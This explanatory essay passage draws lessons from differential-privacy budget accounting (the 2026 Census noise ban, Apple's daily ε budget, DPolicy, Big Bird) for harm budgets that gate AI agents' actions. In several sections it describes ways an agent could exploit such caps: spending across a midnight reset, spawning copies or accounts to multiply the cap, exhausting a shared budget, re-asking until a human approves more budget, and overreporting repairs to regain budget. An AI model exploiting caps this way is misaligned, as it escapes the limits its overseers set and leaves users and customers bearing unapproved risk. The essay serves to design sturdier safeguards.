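The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bans "noise infusion" from all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead coarsen their data, such as by rounding or grouping, and may withhold figures as a last resort. A department spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples, according to Montana Public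 Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

The order doesn't name differential privacy, but the Census Bureau's leaders read it as covering formally private methods, according to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026). The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the ban leaves already published data unchanged. The Bureau plans to release test data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish changing its main annual survey by 2029. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials have conceded they will no longer be able to publish some data. John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the move to differential privacy, expects coarsening to drastically reduce the data's detail.

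Coarsening tables without adding noise also makes it impossible to track cumulative privacy loss, because exact tables have no finite ε to add up. As with the two hospital counts, subtracting one table from another can still reveal one person's answer.

In March 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the same department, published Special Publication 800-226, its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy. The guidelines don't prescribe a value of ε. They advise evaluators to also consider the unit the guarantee protects, the correctness of the software and the security of the raw data. The 2026 order doesn't apply to NIST.

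Users of census data could see that the noise made the data less accurate, but they couldn't see the disclosures it prevented. Users of an AI agent may likewise push for a higher cap on its risk, because they notice every refused action while nobody sees the accidents the cap prevented. Developers can prepare for this by deciding in advance who may change the cap and what evidence they would need.

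### Apple's daily budget

Apple's devices add noise to usage data, such as which emoji people type, before sending it to the company. In 2017, Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues analysed the code of macOS Sierra to find out how Apple managed the privacy budget. Each piece of data had an ε of 1 or 2, but the system allowed up to 16 per day in total across four kinds of data. The budget was renewed every day, so the permitted loss over a year was 5,840.

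Apple disputed this way of adding up the losses. According to Wired, the company objected that the calculation assumed Apple could combine different kinds of data about one user. It also pointed out that it did not keep IP addresses with the reports. Reports reveal much less together if nobody can link them to the same person. But this protection depends on what Apple does with the reports after they arrive, whereas the noise is supposed to protect users even from Apple.

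Apple's public overview of the system lists an ε and a daily limit for each kind of data. For emoji, Apple allows one report a day at ε = 4, which adds up to ε = 1,460 over a year under basic composition. The overview gives no lifetime total. In 2025, Apple extended the approach to its AI features, for example to learn which custom emoji requests are popular.

Küchler and colleagues explain that organisations which publish data regularly often protect only one month of a person's records at a time. This assumes that an attacker can't easily link one month's release to the next. They cite an attack by Gadotti and colleagues that used repeated observations to extract sensitive information from Apple's data collection.

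For an AI agent, a cap of B units of harm per day allows 365B a year. If the budget resets at midnight, the agent can also do 2B within a few minutes by using one day's budget just before midnight and the next day's just after. A cap on any 24-hour period prevents this doubling but leaves the yearly total almost unchanged. Only a second cap that never renews can limit the total. Tang and colleagues similarly asked Apple to set sensible limits on both the daily privacy loss and the loss over a device's lifetime.

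### Scores that decay

Some systems use a risk score that falls over time instead of resetting. Suppose the score loses 10% of its value each day and then rises by the harm the agent does that day. The gate keeps the score at or below 100. An agent whose score has reached 100 can do 10 units of harm every day forever, because the score falls to 90 overnight and returns to 100.

The total harm over T days equals the final score plus everything that decay has removed. The final score is at most 100, and each night removes at most 10, so

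total harm ≤ 100 + 10(T − 1).

The agent can reach this limit by doing 100 units of harm on the first day and 10 on every later day. The total is 3,740 units after the first year and keeps growing without bound. A decaying score therefore caps the rate of harm and the size of a sudden burst, much as a daily budget does.

Decay is appropriate when the harm fades at least as fast as the score. If an agent takes water from a lake and rain replaces a tenth of the shortfall each day, a score that decays by a tenth each day tracks the shortfall. If the agent deletes irreplaceable files, the score falls even though the loss is permanent.

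### Whose budget it is

A cap applies to some unit, such as a task or a user. The table shows the total harm that a cap of 100 allows with different units.

| The cap of 100 applies to | The total grows with | Example | Total allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task | More tasks | 50 tasks | 5,000 |
| Each user account | More accounts | 20 accounts | 2,000 |
| Each copy of the agent | More copies | 30 copies | 3,000 |
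| Each person harmed | More people | 1,000 customers | 100,000 |
| The whole organisation | More organisations | 2 organisations | 200 |

A company that wants to limit both the total harm it causes and the harm to any one customer needs a cap on each. A cap for each customer does little to limit the total, and a cap for the organisation allows all the harm it permits to fall on one customer.

If all copies of an agent share one ledger, running more copies doesn't raise the total cap. This works only if the company can tell which copies and accounts belong together. If it can't, but knows that nobody can open more than 20 accounts, it can cap each account at 5 to keep anyone's total from exceeding 100.

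In privacy accounting, a person with three accounts in a data set can have a privacy loss of up to three times the ε guaranteed for one account. If the guarantee is stated in ρ, the multiplier is nine, because changing all three records can shift the same noisy answer three times as far, and ρ grows with the square of the shift.

Narrow units make a guarantee look stronger than it is. Küchler and colleagues point to research by Houssiau and colleagues showing that wrong assumptions about the unit gave a false sense of privacy in Google's release of location data. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, published viewing and editing statistics with separate guarantees that used different definitions of a user and different time periods. Each guarantee is reasonable alone, but it is hard to work out how much privacy they provide together.

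### Several ledgers for one action

Combining everything into one large budget also causes problems. Küchler and colleagues observe that an ε generally accepted for training a machine-learning model would be far too large for a single count. If an organisation sets one total high enough to allow training, it hardly restricts counts, and lowering the total to suit counts makes training impossible.

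But separate budgets for separate releases don't account for an attacker who combines the releases. Suppose an attacker knows that someone's record was used to train both of two models or neither, and considers the two possibilities equally likely. If independent attacks on the models would each, on its own, make him 75% sure that the record was used, then each multiplies his odds by 3. Together they multiply his odds by 9, which makes him 90% sure.

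DPolicy applies many budgets at once, each expressed as a rule with a scope (which data and releases it covers), a context (for example, internal research or public release) and a differential privacy guarantee. An organisation writes a few general policies, and the software turns them into a detailed set of rules. Before each release, the software combines that release with all earlier ones in each rule's scope and checks that every rule still holds. To save time, it removes rules that other rules already imply.

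A separate limit for each attribute can prevent the privacy loss from concentrating on one of them. Some methods for making synthetic data repeatedly choose which attributes to measure, and nothing stops them from measuring the same one many times. Most of the loss may then fall on one sensitive attribute, such as a diagnosis, even when the total for the whole record looks acceptable.

A gate for AI actions could work in much the same way. A refund to a customer might count against the limits for that task, that customer and the whole company, and the gate would approve it only if all three had room. It would have to check all three limits and record the refund against them in one step. Several limits can still let too much risk through if they all use the same wrong estimate of harm.

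### When one party uses up the budget

A shared ledger stops copies and accounts from multiplying the cap, but it also lets one copy or account use up everyone's budget. Researchers have studied this problem in web advertising. Advertisers want to know whether people who see an advert on one site later buy the product on another. Browser developers have designed systems that measure this with noisy totals, so advertisers don't need to track individuals. The browser keeps a privacy budget and reduces it as sites request reports.

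If each site has its own budget, a company can get more information by registering more sites. A global budget shared by all sites prevents this, but a malicious company can then use it up and leave none for honest advertisers. For example, if the global budget is ε = 10 and each site may use up to 1, ten sites under one owner can exhaust it.

In *Big Bird* (2025), Pierre Tholoniat and colleagues propose quotas on how much of the global budget can be used through any one site that shows adverts or any one site that sells things. The browser also limits how many new sites can start using the budget after each user action. An attacker therefore has to persuade the user to visit many of its sites, which is much harder than registering them.

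AI agents that share a harm budget are open to the same attack. Someone could send a company's email agent harmless requests that use a lot of the budget, until the company's other agents can no longer work. If the total budget is C and each agent has a quota of q, it takes at least C/q agents to exhaust the budget. With a total of 100 and quotas of 25, four agents can do it. With 20 agents and quotas of 5, no group of agents can use another's share, but any budget an agent doesn't need goes unused.

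Quotas need to be tied to an identity that an attacker can't easily copy. If any agent can start another one with a new quota, the limit has the same weakness as a separate budget for each website. *Agent libOS* prevents this by charging a new agent's use to its parent as well. The gate should also charge the budget only for actions it approves. Otherwise, an attacker could use up the budget with refused proposals.

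### When nothing is left

A privacy filter can safely refuse the next operation, since nobody is harmed if a hospital publishes one fewer statistic. But an AI agent may be halfway through moving a customer database when its budget runs out, and stopping there could do more harm than finishing.

The gate can avoid this by reserving part of the budget for ending the task safely. Suppose the cap is 100 units and undoing the move would use at most 5. The gate lets the agent start only if those 5 units can be reserved, and stops ordinary work once the rest is used up. The size of the reserve depends on the task, so the gate has to calculate it before the first irreversible step.

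It can also hand the work over to a person. The ledger should still charge for any harm that people may fail to prevent, which the ledger in *CASEL*'s simulation did not do. People's attention is also limited. If 30 agents each pass on 40 actions a day and a careful review takes two minutes, the company needs 40 hours of review every day.

Letting an agent ask for a larger budget keeps it working but can defeat the purpose of the cap. RATION's soft limits rise after each intervention, so an agent can get more just by trying again. A human approver is a better safeguard only if she doesn't give in to repeated requests. If each request has an independent 10% chance of approval, an agent that asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting approval at least once.

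The approver's interests also matter. In the census, most requests for a larger budget came from people who wanted accurate data, while the privacy loss fell on everyone who had answered the questions. A team that benefits from an agent's work and can also increase the agent's harm budget faces a similar temptation to raise it while others bear the risk. A separate approver who answers to the people at risk has less reason to agree to an increase.

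### When a refill is justified

Privacy loss can't be undone, even by deleting the original data, because nobody can make an observer forget a published table. Küchler and colleagues note that an organisation which wants to keep publishing under a finite budget generally has to retire people whose budgets are used up and replace them with new ones, unless it accepts a time-based unit. Adding new people brings in new budgets but doesn't restore the used ones.

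Correcting the ledger is different from refilling the budget. When the Bureau released its file on detailed ethnic groups, it calculated a ρ of 19.776. A later proof halved this to 9.888 for the same published data. The Bureau could safely remove the difference from its ledger because the privacy loss had never been as large as first calculated.

As with spending caps, the gate can reserve part of the budget before an action and settle the amount afterwards, for any harm that it can measure promptly and completely. For example, if a transfer could lose $100, the gate reserves $100. If the bank then confirms that the transfer reached the right person, the gate can return the full $100 to a budget that caps actual losses.

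If a budget caps the probability of a catastrophe, the gate can't return the charge for an action that turns out to be safe, because a safe result doesn't cancel the risk that the agent took. Suppose the cap is 1% and each action has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the budget allows ten actions. If the gate returns the charge after each safe action, the budget is full again before every new one. After 1,000 actions, the chance that a catastrophe has happened is about 63%, although the recorded use never exceeded 0.1%.

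Repair can justify a refill when it removes the harm that the ledger counts. If an agent deletes a file worth 10 units and someone restores it from a backup, the company can return up to 10 units to the budget, but it should subtract units for any harm done while the file was missing. If an agent takes a service offline for an hour each day and then restores it, there is no lasting damage, but customers still lose 365 hours of service a year. Someone other than the agent should confirm the repair, because an agent that earns budget by reporting repairs has an incentive to overreport them.

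Developers may also decide to accept new risk after a budget runs out, for example because the agent's work has become more valuable. They should then add the new allowance to the lifetime total, since the earlier risk still counts. Ten successive budgets that each allow a 1% chance of catastrophe together allow a chance of about 9.6%, even if the developers review the agent carefully before granting each one.
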